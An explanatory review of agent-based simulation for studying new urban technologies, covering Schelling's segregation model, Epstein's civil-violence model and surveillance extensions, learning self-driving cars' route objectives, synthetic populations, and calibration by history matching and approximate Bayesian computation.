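# Agent-based models of new technologies in cities: scenario exploration and policy use

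## What an agent-based model of a city is and why it is used for new technologies

An agent-based model is a computer simulation of many actors, such as people, households, vehicles and firms. Each actor, or agent, has its own attributes and follows its own rules, and the behaviour of the whole system results from how the agents affect one another. Social scientists have built such models since at least the 1960s. They have used them to study traffic jams, housing markets, crime and epidemics in cities, and to explore what a new technology might do before it is widespread.

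A transport planner might ask what would happen to traffic, and to people who rely on the bus, if a ride in a robotaxi (a self-driving vehicle that carries paying passengers) cost little more than a bus ticket. Some bus passengers would switch to robotaxis, some drivers would sell their cars, and some people who used to stay at home would begin to travel. Robotaxis would also drive empty between passengers, and this extra traffic would slow the buses. If enough passengers left, the bus company might run fewer buses and so lose others who would have preferred to stay. The planner needs to know how large each effect is and how strongly it affects the others.

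### Why past data cannot settle the question

The planner could start with existing records of fares and journeys. A standard method is linear regression, which assumes that each unit of change in one variable goes with a constant change in another and finds the constant that best fits the data. Suppose the records show that whenever taxi fares fell by 10%, bus journeys fell by 1%. The planner could extend that line to a fare cut of 70%, but, as Elsenbroich and Badham (2022) point out in *Negotiating a Future that is not like the Past*, no dataset exists against which to check the extended line. Every fare in the records had to cover a driver's wage, and the bus company may never have lost enough passengers to rethink its routes. Machine learning finds more flexible patterns, but its practitioners usually test them on a held-back portion of the same dataset, which was collected under the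 same conditions as the rest.

A pilot scheme would supply new data, but it has a related weakness. Elsenbroich and Badham draw on a critique of randomised trials by the philosopher Nancy Cartwright and Jeremy Hardie. A trial can show that a measure worked in one place, but concluding that it will work elsewhere, or at another scale, requires a further argument about causes. A hundred robotaxis in one suburb will barely change the traffic, so a pilot of that size would provide little evidence about the effects of ten thousand.

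Elsenbroich and Badham therefore want modellers to combine data with theory, meaning explicit assumptions about what causes what. They compare the problem to weather forecasting. Predicting that tomorrow will be much like today works on most days, but it fails on the day of the storm, when a forecast would be most useful. An agent-based model is one way to write causal assumptions down and work out their consequences. They acknowledge that the method can handle a changed world only as far as the modeller already understands what the change might bring. For example, a simulated bus company will not cut its timetable if the modeller has not thought of that possibility.

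### Four conditions, and two neighbouring methods

Researchers have argued for decades over what counts as an agent. Polhill, Ge and colleagues (2019), in *Crossing the chasm*, offer a working definition with four conditions:

- The model represents a sufficient number of entities individually. (They concede that no sharp line separates too few from enough.)
- Each entity has attributes that belong to it and not to the others.
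- Each entity has some behaviour of its own, which it is responsible for causing.
- That behaviour can change the attributes of other entities, directly or indirectly.

In a robotaxi model, one entity might be a resident with a home address, a modest income and no car. Every morning the resident compares the cost and likely travel time of the bus and the robotaxi, and picks one. If the resident picks the robotaxi, one more vehicle joins the queue at a junction, and a bus passenger on the other side of town arrives late for work. The resident affects the passenger only through traffic, which is what "indirectly" means in the fourth condition.

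Furtado (2023), in *Simulation Modeling as a Policy Tool*, gives the calculation in its general form, which comes from Joshua Epstein and Robert Axtell's 1996 book on artificial societies:

*A*ₜ₊₁ = *f*(*A*ₜ, *E*ₜ)
*E*ₜ₊₁ = *g*(*A*ₜ, *E*ₜ)

Here *A*ₜ stands for the state of all the agents at step *t*, and *E*ₜ for the state of their environment, such as the queues on each road. The rules *f* compute the agents' next state from the present state of both agents and environment, and the rules *g* compute the environment's next state in the same way. The computer applies both sets of rules repeatedly. Crooks, Heppenstall and colleagues (2021) observe in *Agent-Based Modeling and the City* that many of the rules are plain if-then statements. A reader can follow each of these, but usually the only way to find out what a large number of agents will do after thousands of steps is to run the model.

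An aggregate model, by contrast, describes the whole population with a single set of variables, for example by expressing total bus journeys as a function of the average fare and the average income. This is often good enough. An engineer timing the lights at a single junction may need only a few equations for flow and speed, which can yield one best answer. Furtado treats the two approaches as complementary. Aggregate equations become hard to work with when the outcome depends on who lives where, or on people who keep adjusting to one another.

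Agent-based models are harder to distinguish from microsimulations, which also represent people one at a time. According to Malleson, Birkin and colleagues (2022), in *Agent-Based Modelling for Urban Analytics*, the units in a microsimulation are less likely to interact and may behave in simpler ways. A microsimulation of cheap robotaxis might work out which households would save money by switching, but it typically wouldn't model how one household's choice could slow another household's bus. It would therefore be weak on the fourth condition of Polhill and colleagues' definition. Malleson and colleagues add that there is no clean division between the two methods and that researchers sometimes use the terms interchangeably.

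Simulating interactions between people adds computing time. Malleson and colleagues report that members of their group rewrote a large microsimulation of Covid-19, cutting the time for a run on a desktop computer from more than two hours to under five seconds. They warn against expecting the same gain in other models, because this speed-up depended on the simulated people interacting little with one another.

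### A worked example: Schelling's model of segregation

The best-known agent-based model is the American economist Thomas Schelling's model of neighbourhoods, which he built to learn what separation between two groups can reveal about the wishes of their members. Schelling's *Models of Segregation* (1969) varies the ratio of the two groups, how many neighbours like themselves people demand, and the size of the neighbourhood they care about. *The Math of Segregation*, in American Scientist, describes the first version as a pencil-and-paper exercise with plus signs and zeros along a line, in which an unhappy agent could move only if the move would make it happy.

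In a miniature version, ten people stand in a row, five football fans (F) and five baseball fans (B). Each person's neighbours are the two people on each side, or fewer near the ends. A person is content if at least half of their neighbours support the same sport as they do, so nobody objects to an even mix. A discontented person may move anywhere in the row where they would be content, including between two people.

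| Moves so far | The row | Places of discontented people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | F B F B F B F B F B | 2, 9 |
| 1 | F F B B F B F B F B | 2, 3, 5, 9 |
| 2 | F F F B B B F B F B | 7, 9 |
| 3 | F F F F B B B B F B | 9 |
| 4 | F F F F F B B B B B | none |

The row begins perfectly mixed, and eight of the ten people are content. The baseball fan in place 2 is discontented because two neighbours are football fans and only one is a baseball fan, and so moves a little to the right. That move makes three people discontented who had been content and had not moved themselves. After three more moves, the two groups are completely separate. The average share of like-minded neighbours has risen from 47% to 85%, although no one needed more than 50% to be content. In a row this short, the separated arrangement and its mirror image are the only ones that leave everybody content.

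On a larger board the groups form patches. Crooks and colleagues show this on a grid of 11 by 11 cells, with agents who want only 30% of their neighbours to be like themselves. Separate neighbourhoods still form from a random start, and they become more sharply separate as the share that agents want rises towards 70%. An observer who saw only the final pattern could easily conclude, wrongly, that the residents disliked each other.

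Schelling's model shows that mild preferences are enough to produce strong separation, so strong separation does not prove strong preferences. It does not show that mild preferences divided any actual city. In *Dynamic Models of Segregation*, Schelling (1971) called the work an abstract study and named other sources of segregation, including the practices of organisations. A web page on the model, *The Schelling Model* (2012), calls it "extremely beautiful" but says it has "absolutely nothing to do with" how racial segregation arose in America.

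The robotaxi question is similar. Each passenger who leaves the bus for a robotaxi may be making a small, sensible choice, even if none of them wanted the cut in bus service that follows. A model in Schelling's style could show that such a spiral is possible, but modellers need data about a particular town to estimate whether it would happen there.

### Tying a model to a real place

Modellers seldom have detailed records of every resident, so they create a synthetic population, which is an artificial set of people and households whose statistics match the city's census and survey data. No simulated person corresponds to a real one, but each simulated district has about the right number of, say, retired people living alone.

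The next step is calibration, which means adjusting the model's parameters until its output matches observed data. Malleson and colleagues describe a model of Otley, a small town in England, where sensors counted nearby mobile phones without tracking them. Crols and Malleson used the 2011 census to simulate residents' common activities, such as work, school and shopping. When only commuters moved around the simulated town, the pedestrian counts were far below the sensors' counts. Adding retired people brought them closer, and the researchers expected schoolchildren to narrow the gap further. The comparison guided their choice of parameters and exposed a group the model had left out.

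Validation means testing whether a model is good enough for its stated purpose. Furtado cautions modellers against validating a model on the data they used to calibrate it, since a model adjusted to fit some figures will naturally fit them. Even when a model fits well, different rules can fit the same data equally well, a problem modellers call equifinality. For example, a model might match pedestrian counts on a high street because pensioners walk to the shops in the morning, or because office workers go out for coffee. The sensor data could not distinguish these explanations, but they would predict different pedestrian counts once cheap robotaxis began to carry pensioners from door to door.

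A forecast is a claim about what will happen, which people can later check. A scenario is a stated set of assumptions whose consequences the model computes, with no claim that those assumptions are likely to come true. For example, "Bus use will fall by a fifth by 2030" is a forecast, while "If robotaxi fares halve and the bus timetable stays as it is, simulated bus use falls by a fifth" is a scenario result.

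Elsenbroich and Badham illustrate the second kind of work with JuSt-Social, an agent-based model for planners in North East England during the Covid-19 pandemic. Simulated people moved about at random and could infect those near them. The user represented restrictions such as social distancing by lowering people's activity, and could lower it almost to zero for a proportion who were shielding. The user adjusted these settings until simulated hospital admissions resembled the recorded ones, then ran the scenario forward to estimate how many beds hospitals might need. Such results are called "justified stories", because the theory in the model makes each story coherent and the match with data makes it plausible. Elsenbroich and Badham do not think a close match makes a model suitable for prediction, because different processes can produce the same outcome (equifinality).

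Modellers could use weekly hospital admissions to find errors in a pandemic model while planners were using it. For a technology that is barely in use, they can check the simulated city against today's traffic, but they have much less data for checking how it responds to the technology. They usually base that response on surveys, related products and judgement. Malleson and colleagues raise the same problem more generally, asking how modellers can simulate behaviour that is absent from their data.

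### The argument for simulating AI's effects on cities

Malleson and colleagues nonetheless regard this as a promising use of the method. They belong to the urban analytics programme of the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and artificial intelligence. In their review, they explain that modellers can use AI to build better agents, for example by having neural networks choose what simulated drivers do, and can also use agent-based models to study AI. They suggest that the method can "perhaps" make its strongest contribution through the second use, by helping people understand what AI may do to cities.

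They start from the observation that AI has become part of how cities work. When they wrote in 2022, self-driving cars were already on some city streets, and they expected autonomous lorries, buses and aircraft to follow. Digital technology was also changing commuting and shopping habits that had long looked stable. Such changes could lead planners to rethink roads, public spaces, housing and land use. It is unclear how far the changes will go, and the people affected will respond to one another as well as to the technology. Extrapolating from old data works badly under these conditions, so a model of interacting individuals can be useful.

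They give particular weight to social outcomes. At the time, the group was using agent-based models to study how self-driving vehicles might affect pedestrian movement and elderly people's mobility, and how quickly different social groups would adopt the vehicles. Any of these could widen or reduce existing inequalities. A citywide average would hide the difference, but in a model with individual agents, a researcher can look up what happened to simulated residents over 75 or those without a car.

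The review cites *Exploratory Models in a Time of Big Data* (Mazur and Manley, 2016) for its claim that agent-based modelling is an important way to explore such scenarios. Manley also co-wrote the review, so the citation shows how long this group of researchers has held the idea more than it provides independent support.

This argument comes from people who build these models and describes what they hope the models can do. In the passage, they announce projects but report no findings. The same review lists reasons for caution. Calibration and validation have been "key challenges" for years, and combining several models may introduce inconsistencies that are hard to spot. Cities also adopt new technologies over the medium term, which some fields, including economics, consider the hardest period to predict because the near future resembles the present and systems settle down in the long run.

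The method had not become routine in research either, and its use in government has been rarer still. Polhill and colleagues counted how many academic papers from 2008 to 2017 that mentioned a model or simulation also mentioned agents. In urban systems, 30 out of 4,628 did (0.65%), and the share was below 1% in every field they checked. They acknowledged that their search terms were crude, but thought the true figure would have to be ten to a hundred times higher before they could call the method established.

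### Seven purposes, and why a model can fail at a second one

How good such a model is depends on its purpose. Furtado lists seven purposes for simulation models, following a scheme by Edmonds and colleagues (2019). The examples here apply the scheme to robotaxis.

| Purpose | What the modeller undertakes to do | A robotaxi example |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Anticipate data that the modeller does not yet know, accurately enough to be useful | State next year's bus passenger numbers before the counts come in |
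| Explanation | Show a possible chain of causes behind something observed | Reproduce a fall in bus use that followed a robotaxi launch |
| Description | Represent what matters about one particular case | Capture one town's streets, buses and travel habits |
| Theoretical exploration | Work out how a set of rules behaves in general | Vary fares and fleet sizes in an imaginary city |
| Illustration | Make an idea clear with an example | Show that a bus service can collapse although most passengers like it |
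| Analogy | Offer an informal way of thinking about something | Compare passengers leaving the bus to Schelling's residents |
| Social learning | Help a group reach a shared understanding | Have planners, bus drivers and disabled residents build a model together |

How a model should be tested depends on its purpose. A model that residents and planners build together succeeds if they come to understand one another's view of the problem, and it need not match any data. A model for prediction must match data that were not used to build it. Furtado lists confusion over a model's purpose among the common misuses of models in policy. The risk is greater because, by the time a model reaches policymakers, probably no outsider has audited it and only a few people can run it properly.

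Schelling's model shows what goes wrong when an illustration is mistaken for an explanation. Its one example is enough to prove that mild preferences can separate two groups, but it does not explain segregation in Chicago, because nothing in it connects to evidence about Chicago. A similar confusion surrounded *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 study that used an aggregate model of the world economy to show how delayed feedback could lead to collapse. *The Limits to Growth* stated that its graphs were not exact predictions, but many readers took them as predictions anyway, and critics attacked them as bad ones.

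A model that reproduces the past may still fail to predict the future. Its builders knew the past when they chose the rules and adjusted the parameters, and they may have captured accidents of that period along with its causes. If the Otley researchers had matched every sensor in town, they would have had a good account of how people moved around Otley while the sensors were running. To claim that the model could also predict foot traffic after robotaxis arrive, they would have to state the figures in advance and compare them with new counts, preferably in several towns. Nobody can run that test until robotaxis are there in large numbers.

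## What small abstract models show

A model with a few rules and some invented agents can show whether those rules could produce a certain result, and under what conditions, even if it cannot yet be tested against a real city. Schelling's model did this for segregation. Researchers have since used such models to study cameras and phone tracking in public squares, and self-driving cars that choose their own routes.

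### Epstein's rule for rebellion

The surveillance research builds on a model of unrest by Joshua Epstein, co-author of the 1996 book on artificial societies. Epstein, in *Modeling civil violence* (2002), put simulated citizens and police officers on a grid and let them move at random. Each citizen has a level of grievance against the government:

*G* = *H*(1 − *L*)

Here *H* is the hardship the citizen feels and *L* is the government's legitimacy in the citizen's eyes, both between 0 and 1. If *L* is 1, hardship causes no grievance. Epstein's example is London during the Blitz, when people suffered badly but did not blame their government.

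Citizens also estimate their chance of arrest from what they can see nearby:

*P* = 1 − exp(−*k*·*C*/*A*)

*C* is the number of police officers in view. *A* is the number of rebels in view, including the citizen who is deciding. Epstein set the constant *k* to 2.3, so that a lone rebel facing one officer expects arrest with a probability of about 90%. The citizen multiplies *P* by a personal aversion to risk, *R*, and rebels if

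*G* − *R*·*P* > *T*

where *T* is a small threshold, 0.1 in Epstein's runs.

A citizen with *H* = 0.8, *L* = 0.5 and *R* = 0.5 has a grievance of 0.4. With one officer in view and no other rebels, *C*/*A* is 1 and *P* is 0.90. The left side of the rule is 0.40 − 0.45 = −0.05, so the citizen stays quiet. If three other people are already rebelling, *C*/*A* is 0.25 and *P* drops to 0.44. The left side is then 0.40 − 0.22 = 0.18, so the citizen rebels even though their grievance is unchanged.

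The next table applies the rule to three citizens who each have a grievance of 0.4 but differ in their aversion to risk. One officer is watching. Each cell gives *G* − *R*·*P*, and the citizen rebels if this value is above 0.1.

| Others already rebelling | *P* | Bold citizen (*R* = 0.2) | Cautious citizen (*R* = 0.4) | More cautious citizen (*R* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.22, rebels | 0.04, quiet | −0.05, quiet |
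| 1 | 0.68 | 0.26, rebels | 0.13, rebels | 0.06, quiet |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.29, rebels | 0.19, rebels | 0.13, rebels |

The bold citizen rebels first. The second joins after seeing one rebel, and the third joins after seeing two. If the officer arrests the bold citizen before the others look around, neither of them rebels.

Epstein found the same dependence on timing in the full model. When he lowered legitimacy from 0.9 to 0.2 in small steps, no outburst followed, because the police arrested the angriest citizens one at a time. A single drop from 0.9 to 0.7 set off a large outburst. In runs with constant legitimacy, outbursts came about 60 time steps apart on average, with long calm periods between them. He wrote that he made "no pretense" of measuring hardship or legitimacy, and wanted to know first whether such simple rules could generate recognisable patterns.

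### How much depends on one formula

Other modellers could not get the outbursts from the formula as Epstein printed it. *Rebellion*, a version of the model in the widely used agent-based modelling environment NetLogo, rounds *C*/*A* down to a whole number. The estimated chance of arrest is then zero as soon as rebels outnumber police, and at least 90% otherwise. According to its documentation, the model does not alternate between calm and outburst without this rounding. Thron and Jackson (2015), in *Practicality of Agent-Based Modeling of Civil Violence*, also found no outbursts with the original formula, but got them with a smooth curve that rises steeply once a crowd reaches a critical size. The outbursts therefore seem to occur only if people begin to feel safe fairly suddenly as the crowd grows.

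Thron and Jackson then varied the share of citizens who could ever rebel. Raising it from 60% to 100% made large outbursts about a thousand times as frequent. Nobody has measured that share in a real population, or established how to measure *H* and *L* for this purpose. Thron and Jackson also objected that outbursts in the model start where officers moving at random leave a gap, whereas real riots often follow an event that causes outrage, such as the shooting of Mark Duggan before the London riots of 2011. They concluded that the model is better suited to understanding behaviour qualitatively than to quantifying it.

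### Adding surveillance

In *The Potentials and Limitations of Agent-Based Models for Urban Digital Twins*, Shtaierman, Fontes and Lütge (2025) extended the NetLogo version to a "smart city", one full of sensors and automated services. They wanted to know which kinds of surveillance best suppress crowd violence, and what would follow if a city connected such a model to a digital twin (a computer model of a real place that is updated with data from it).

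Their simulated square has 1,600 cells, and each run covers four hours in steps of ten seconds. Citizens can be quiet, agitated, violent or jailed. Every ten minutes, cameras look for violent agents within range and remove them from the simulation permanently. Violent agents steer clear of visible cameras and sometimes destroy them, but they cannot avoid hidden ones. The researchers tested three kinds of surveillance:

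- **Centralised surveillance**, which includes cameras, phone tracking, mass messages to phones and phone jamming. They also varied the number of police.
- **Coveillance**, in which citizens watch one another, for example because an app pays them to.
- **Selfveillance**, in which citizens watch their own behaviour, encouraged by information campaigns and self-tracking apps.

Shtaierman and colleagues measured success by a "civil violence rate", the number of agitated and violent agents divided by the total. Visible cameras alone cut the rate by roughly 20–30% and became less effective as their number grew. Hidden cameras worked better but made the rate swing up and down. They recommend a low number of both. However, they also report that more visible cameras went with less violence in the mixed runs, and they do not reconcile this with their recommendation. More police lowered the rate, but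 keeping it low took a very large force on top of heavy surveillance.

Phone jamming alone, at a setting of 0.2, produced a rate of 90%. Combining phone tracking with mass messages did no better than messages alone. Coveillance and selfveillance both made the number of violent agents fall exponentially, and selfveillance outperformed all the phone measures.

The finding on selfveillance depends heavily on how the researchers wrote the rules. A simulated citizen becomes agitated or violent when a weighted sum of influences crosses a threshold. The researchers decided in advance whether each influence would raise or lower the sum, then tuned the weights by trial and error. Cameras and coveillance lower one part of the calculation and raise another, so they can calm or provoke a citizen. Selfveillance can only lower the sum, so no simulated citizen can become angrier because a government campaign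 seems patronising. The runs show how strong the assumed calming effect is relative to the other assumed effects, but they provide no evidence that real campaigns calm anyone.

### What the surveillance model leaves out

The simulated cameras in Shtaierman and colleagues' model never mistake a peaceful person for a violent one, though the researchers warn that such errors can have severe consequences in practice. Police in the model can, however, jail agitated agents, who the researchers say behave no differently from quiet ones. The results include no penalty for these arrests, which even lower the civil violence rate because it counts agitated agents but not jailed ones.

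The score also counts a quiet square as a good outcome. A real crowd might be protesting against a corrupt government, but the model does not distinguish justified grievances from unjustified ones. Shtaierman and colleagues open their article with the right to peaceful assembly and end it by asking on whose behalf such systems would manage a city. One harm they mention is the chilling effect, which *The chilling effects of digital dataveillance* (Büchi, Festic and Latzer, 2022) describes as a form of self-censorship in which people restrict what they say and do online when they sense that someone is collecting their data. The score would count a citizen who kept quiet out of fear as a success.

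The program also omits loss of trust. It calculates the government's legitimacy only when a run begins, so arrests during the run do not reduce anyone's trust. Lemos, Lopes and Coelho (2014), in *An Agent-Based Model of Civil Violence with Imprisonment Delay and Legitimacy Feedback*, had already shown that this can matter. They added reporters to Epstein's model and made legitimacy fall with each arrest and each fight that a reporter recorded, then recover as memories faded. Without this feedback, an average of 86 of the 1,120 citizens were rebelling at any time, in separate bursts. With it, the average was 267 and the unrest never stopped. When they doubled the longest jail term, the average fell back to 83, but 545 citizens, almost half the population, were in jail.

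Those figures are invented, as are the ones they correct, and Lemos and colleagues say that their mechanism needs real data. The figures are still a reason to doubt the ranking of surveillance measures, because a measure that works through arrests might look much worse in a model where arrests reduce support for the government.

Models of this family can be compared with observations. According to *An agent-based model of urban insurgence*, Fonoberova and colleagues validated an extension of Epstein's model against crime data from 5,660 US cities. Because the data concerned crime, however, a planner could not use them to learn how a crowd would respond to hidden cameras or a self-tracking app.

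### Self-driving cars that learn their routes

Route choice is a natural subject for agent-based models because drivers who all pick the quickest road slow one another down. In *Impact of Collective Behaviors of Autonomous Vehicles on Urban Traffic Dynamics*, Akman, Psarou and colleagues (2025) found that if software chose the routes for a third of the cars in a town, the effect on people who still drove themselves would depend partly on the software's objective.

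The model uses the real street map of Csömör, a small town in Hungary, with hypothetical traffic. Each of 1,200 drivers sets off at a fixed time within the same hour, from one of two starting points to one of two destinations, and chooses among three routes. A traffic simulator calculates how long every trip takes. Each round represents one day.

A simulated human driver remembers an expected travel time for each route. After each trip, the new expectation for the route just driven is 80% of the old one plus 20% of the latest travel time. The driver then chooses route *i* with probability

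*p*(*i*) = exp(*β*·*c*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*β*·*c*ⱼ)

where *c*ᵢ is the expected time on that route and *β* is a negative number that differs between drivers. Quicker routes are more likely but never certain. With *β* = −0.5 and only two routes, one unit of time apart, the driver would take the quicker one about 62% of the time.

After 1,000 days, Akman and colleagues replaced 377 of the drivers with self-driving cars that choose routes by reinforcement learning. Each car tries routes, receives a score after every trip, and comes to favour the routes that score well. The human drivers kept their expectations fixed until day 4,000, and then both humans and cars learned until day 6,000. In each experiment all the self-driving cars had the same objective, but they did not communicate. The researchers ran each of six objectives three times and averaged the results, which the table compares with travel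 times before the switch.

| Objective | What each car tries to do | Self-driving cars' trips | Human drivers' trips | All trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Shorten its own trip | 4.6% shorter | 0.7% longer | 1.0% shorter |
| Collaborative | Shorten its own trip and those of other self-driving cars | 4.3% shorter | 0.7% longer | 0.9% shorter |
| Competitive | Shorten its own trip and lengthen human drivers' trips | 4.6% shorter | 0.8% longer | 0.9% shorter |
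| Social | Shorten its own trip and everyone's average | 4.2% shorter | 0.7% longer | 0.9% shorter |
| Altruistic | Shorten everyone's average | 23.1% longer | 0.3% shorter | 7.1% longer |
| Malicious | Lengthen human drivers' trips | 36.3% longer | 5.4% longer | 15.1% longer |

Under the first four objectives, the average trip became shorter, but the remaining 823 human drivers lost a little time, 0.7% or about two seconds on a five-minute trip. The learning cars crowded onto the most favourable routes, and on the journey the researchers examined most closely, slightly more people ended up on the slowest route. Human drivers travelling between some pairs of places were worse off, while others saw no change or gained.

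The altruistic cars did badly at their own objective. Akman and colleagues take this as a sign that the behaviour is hard to learn in their setting, probably because one car's choice barely changes the average for everybody, so the car can learn little from its score about which route to take. A city that required operators to adopt an altruistic objective might not get altruistic results.

The same research group got a much worse outcome from selfish cars on a simpler network. *Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Routing Decisions* (Psarou, Akman and colleagues, 2025) simulates 22 drivers who choose between a short road without right of way and a longer road with it. When all the drivers were human and had settled on the short road, the average trip took 53 seconds. The researchers then replaced ten of them with selfish learning cars and tried seven learning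 algorithms. Depending on the algorithm, the average trip took between 54 and 72 seconds. Five of the algorithms never settled on the better route, and the other two needed thousands of simulated days to do so.

On a similar network, Psarou, Gorczyca and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, added to each car's score the delay it caused others, measured by rerunning the simulation without that car. With a learning method similar to the one in the Csömör study, self-driving cars' trips fell from 64 to 59 seconds and human drivers' trips from 70 to 52. Both groups gained partly because the best arrangement for each driver on this network is also the best for all, which the researchers note is rare in complex systems. They also reported shorter trips on the street network of a real town, Saint-Arnoult.

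In these simulations, self-driving cars made human drivers slightly slower, much slower or faster, depending on the road layout, the learning algorithm and the scoring rule. A regulator could use this to decide what to ask an operator, such as whether its cars learn on public roads and whether their software accounts for the delays they cause. None of the percentages is an estimate for a real town, including Csömör. Its simulated residents cannot leave earlier, take a bus or stay at home, and the researchers chose the number of drivers, their starting points and their three routes. Changing any of these could change the size of the effect or reverse it. Akman and colleagues say that conclusions about real traffic require problems of a realistic scale.

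## Fitting a model to data and running many scenarios

The researchers in the Csömör study simulated cars on a real street map but invented the travellers. To get results for an actual city, a modeller needs simulated residents who resemble the real ones, and must calibrate their behaviour against observations of that city. Both steps depend on past data. To study a technology that those data do not cover, researchers run the fitted model under many assumptions about the future and look for policies that work tolerably under most of them.

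### From census tables to simulated people

Modellers build a synthetic population from published tables, such as the ages of people in a district or the number of commuters between two towns. Torre, Artigues and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic populations for epidemic, demographic and mobility modeling*, did this for the whole of Spain, metropolitan France and Italy. Their program builds each country in four steps:

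1. For each census tract, a small area with its own statistics, the program draws households at random in the proportions that the local data show. In Italy and Spain, one draw might be an adult man, an adult woman and a teenage girl. The program gives each member an exact age from the local age distribution and assigns the household a home in the tract.
2. It makes each person employed, a student or neither, again in local proportions.
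3. It uses commuting flows between municipalities to pick where each person works or studies, and then chooses a building there. Secondary pupils go only to places that have a secondary school.
4. It gives people daily hours. For Spain these come from a time-use survey, for France from a survey of working conditions, and for Italy from opening hours and trade-union agreements.

The synthetic populations of Spain and Italy are 0.04% and 0.03% too small, and that of France is 2.5% too small, or about 1.6 million people. In Rome, the program exactly reproduced the number of people in about 98% of the census tracts. The match was worse in Madrid, where the median tract had 5.9% too many people and 90% of tracts had between 13.7% too few and 16.5% too many.

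Most of these comparisons use census figures much like those that went into the program, so they mainly show that it reproduced its inputs accurately. Torre and colleagues also checked their results on which age groups live together against outside data from earlier contact studies. The correlations ranged from 0.67 to 0.97, depending on the country and the study.

A model can also match its data closely when some of those data are old. The Italian households follow a sample from the 2001 census, and the Italian commuting flows date from 2011. Simulated Romans therefore live in the right places in the right numbers, but their families and journeys to work reflect older patterns. The fields common to all three countries also leave out income, car ownership and driving licences, so a modeller studying robotaxis would have to add them from another survey.

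### Ruling out settings that cannot match the data

Simulated residents need rules for choices like whether to take the bus or drive. These rules have parameters, such as how much a person will pay to save ten minutes, that modellers can seldom measure directly and so have to calibrate.

Sometimes a general set of rules does fairly well without any local tuning. Reia, de Arruda and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Universal Urban Patterns-of-Life Simulation*, gave simulated residents of several American metropolitan areas the same needs for food, recreation and errands. They scored the resulting trips against a national travel survey on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, and most scores were above 0.80. For Cleveland, they weakened the residents' need for food and strengthened their need for errands, which raised the score for destinations from 0.91 to 0.98. They used the same survey, which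 had only 382 respondents in Cleveland, both to guide these changes and to measure the gain.

Tuning of this kind ends with one set of values that fits, even though other sets might fit as well. McCulloch, Ge and colleagues (2022), in *Calibrating Agent-Based Models using Uncertainty Quantification Methods*, propose a procedure that keeps every set that could plausibly be right. It begins with history matching, a technique that researchers have also applied to oil reservoirs and the formation of galaxies. The modeller chooses a range for each parameter, runs the model at settings spread across those ranges, and gives each setting an implausibility score. In its usual form the score is

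*I* = |*z* − *f*| / √(*V*ₒ + *V*ₛ + *V*ₘ)

Here *z* is the observed value and *f* is the model's average output at that setting. The three variances allow for different reasons why the two might disagree:

- *V*ₒ, observation uncertainty, allows for errors in the measurement.
- *V*ₛ, ensemble variance, allows for the differences between runs at the same setting that come from the model's random draws.
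- *V*ₘ, model discrepancy, allows for the error that remains because the model simplifies reality.

Suppose a street sensor counts 100 pedestrians an hour and the model produces an average of 130. If the variances are 25, 50 and 25, they add up to 100, which has a square root of 10. The score is the difference of 30 divided by 10, which is 3. McCulloch and colleagues discard any setting that scores 3 or more, so they would discard this one. With the same variances, a setting that produced an average of 125 pedestrians would score 2.5 and be kept. The cut-off comes from a statistical rule under which the correct setting scores below 3 at least 95% of the time.

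The result depends heavily on how much error the modeller expects from the model itself. If the model discrepancy were 69 instead of 25, the variances would add up to 144, the divisor would be 12, and the setting that produced 130 pedestrians would be kept, with a score of 2.5. McCulloch and colleagues estimate the model discrepancy from the spread of the model's errors over a sample of settings, so the test is more lenient for a model whose errors vary widely.

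After the first round, or wave, the modeller samples again from the settings that passed, recalculates the variances and repeats the test until the region of passing settings stops shrinking. If the model has several outputs, the modeller judges each setting by its worst score.

McCulloch and colleagues tried this on a model of territorial birds with two unknowns, the probability that a bird goes scouting for a new territory and the probability that it survives the trip. They started with a range of 0 to 0.5 for scouting and 0.95 to 1 for survival. After three waves, the observations had narrowed the range for survival to between 0.961 and 0.993 but had not narrowed the range for scouting.

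History matching can also reject a model outright, whereas methods that only rank settings always return an answer, however badly the model fits. Andrianakis, Vernon and colleagues (2015), in *Bayesian History Matching of Complex Infectious Disease Models Using Emulation*, point out that if every setting is ruled out, then the assumptions, the error estimates or the code must be wrong. They tested a model of HIV in Uganda with 22 inputs and 18 outputs to match. After nine waves, a run using one of the remaining settings had a 65% chance of matching all 18.

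### Weighing the settings that remain

History matching leaves a collection of possible settings but does not show which are more probable. McCulloch and colleagues estimate this with approximate Bayesian computation. The computer draws a setting at random from the remaining region, runs the model, and keeps the setting if the error is below a chosen tolerance. It repeats this until it has kept, say, a thousand settings. Settings that reproduce the data more often are kept more often, so their frequency among the thousand approximates their probability given the data.

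Ordinary Bayesian statistics requires a formula for the probability of the data at each parameter setting, which modellers usually cannot write down for an agent-based model. They can instead run the model many times at different settings and count the runs whose output matches the data within a set tolerance. The tolerance makes the method approximate. A tight tolerance gives more accurate probabilities but rejects nearly every run.

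For the bird model, the two stages together took 3,185 runs, while an earlier study that used approximate Bayesian computation alone needed more than 11,000 to get similar results. McCulloch and colleagues also ran 91 tests on artificial data with known answers, and history matching kept the correct setting in 90 of them. However, the faster procedure gave ranges that were slightly too narrow. Its final 95% range included the true survival probability in 93% of the tests, compared with 97% without history matching.

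Modellers can test whole rules in the same way. McCulloch and colleagues used a model of Scottish cattle farms from 2000 to 2012 with four possible influences on whether a farmer expands or shrinks the herd: having a successor, treating the farm as a second income, seeing neighbours move into tourism, and being able to hire a manager. They switched each influence on or off, which gave 16 versions of the model. History matching ruled out 12, and the remaining four all included successors and second incomes.

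Approximate Bayesian computation then favoured the two versions in which farmers could hire managers, one with the influence of tourism and one without. Under a strict tolerance, only the version without tourism passed, in 53 of its 100 runs, but under a looser one most runs of both versions passed. It remained uncertain whether the neighbours mattered, despite thirteen years of data on every size of farm.

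These methods need many runs. Malleson and colleagues say that a million is not uncommon. *June* reports that one run of the epidemic model of the same name, covering all of England, takes about ten hours on 64 processor cores. For slow models, researchers build an emulator, a statistical approximation trained on a limited number of full runs. It almost instantly predicts what the model would produce and estimates how wrong that prediction might be. Kimpton, Challenor and Salter (2024) demonstrate the technique on a simple simulation of wolves and sheep in *Uncertainty Quantification for Agent Based Models*. *Improving Policy-Oriented Agent-Based Modeling with History Matching* (2025) uses emulators for the last stage of a calibration, drawing 10,000 samples after four waves of history matching.

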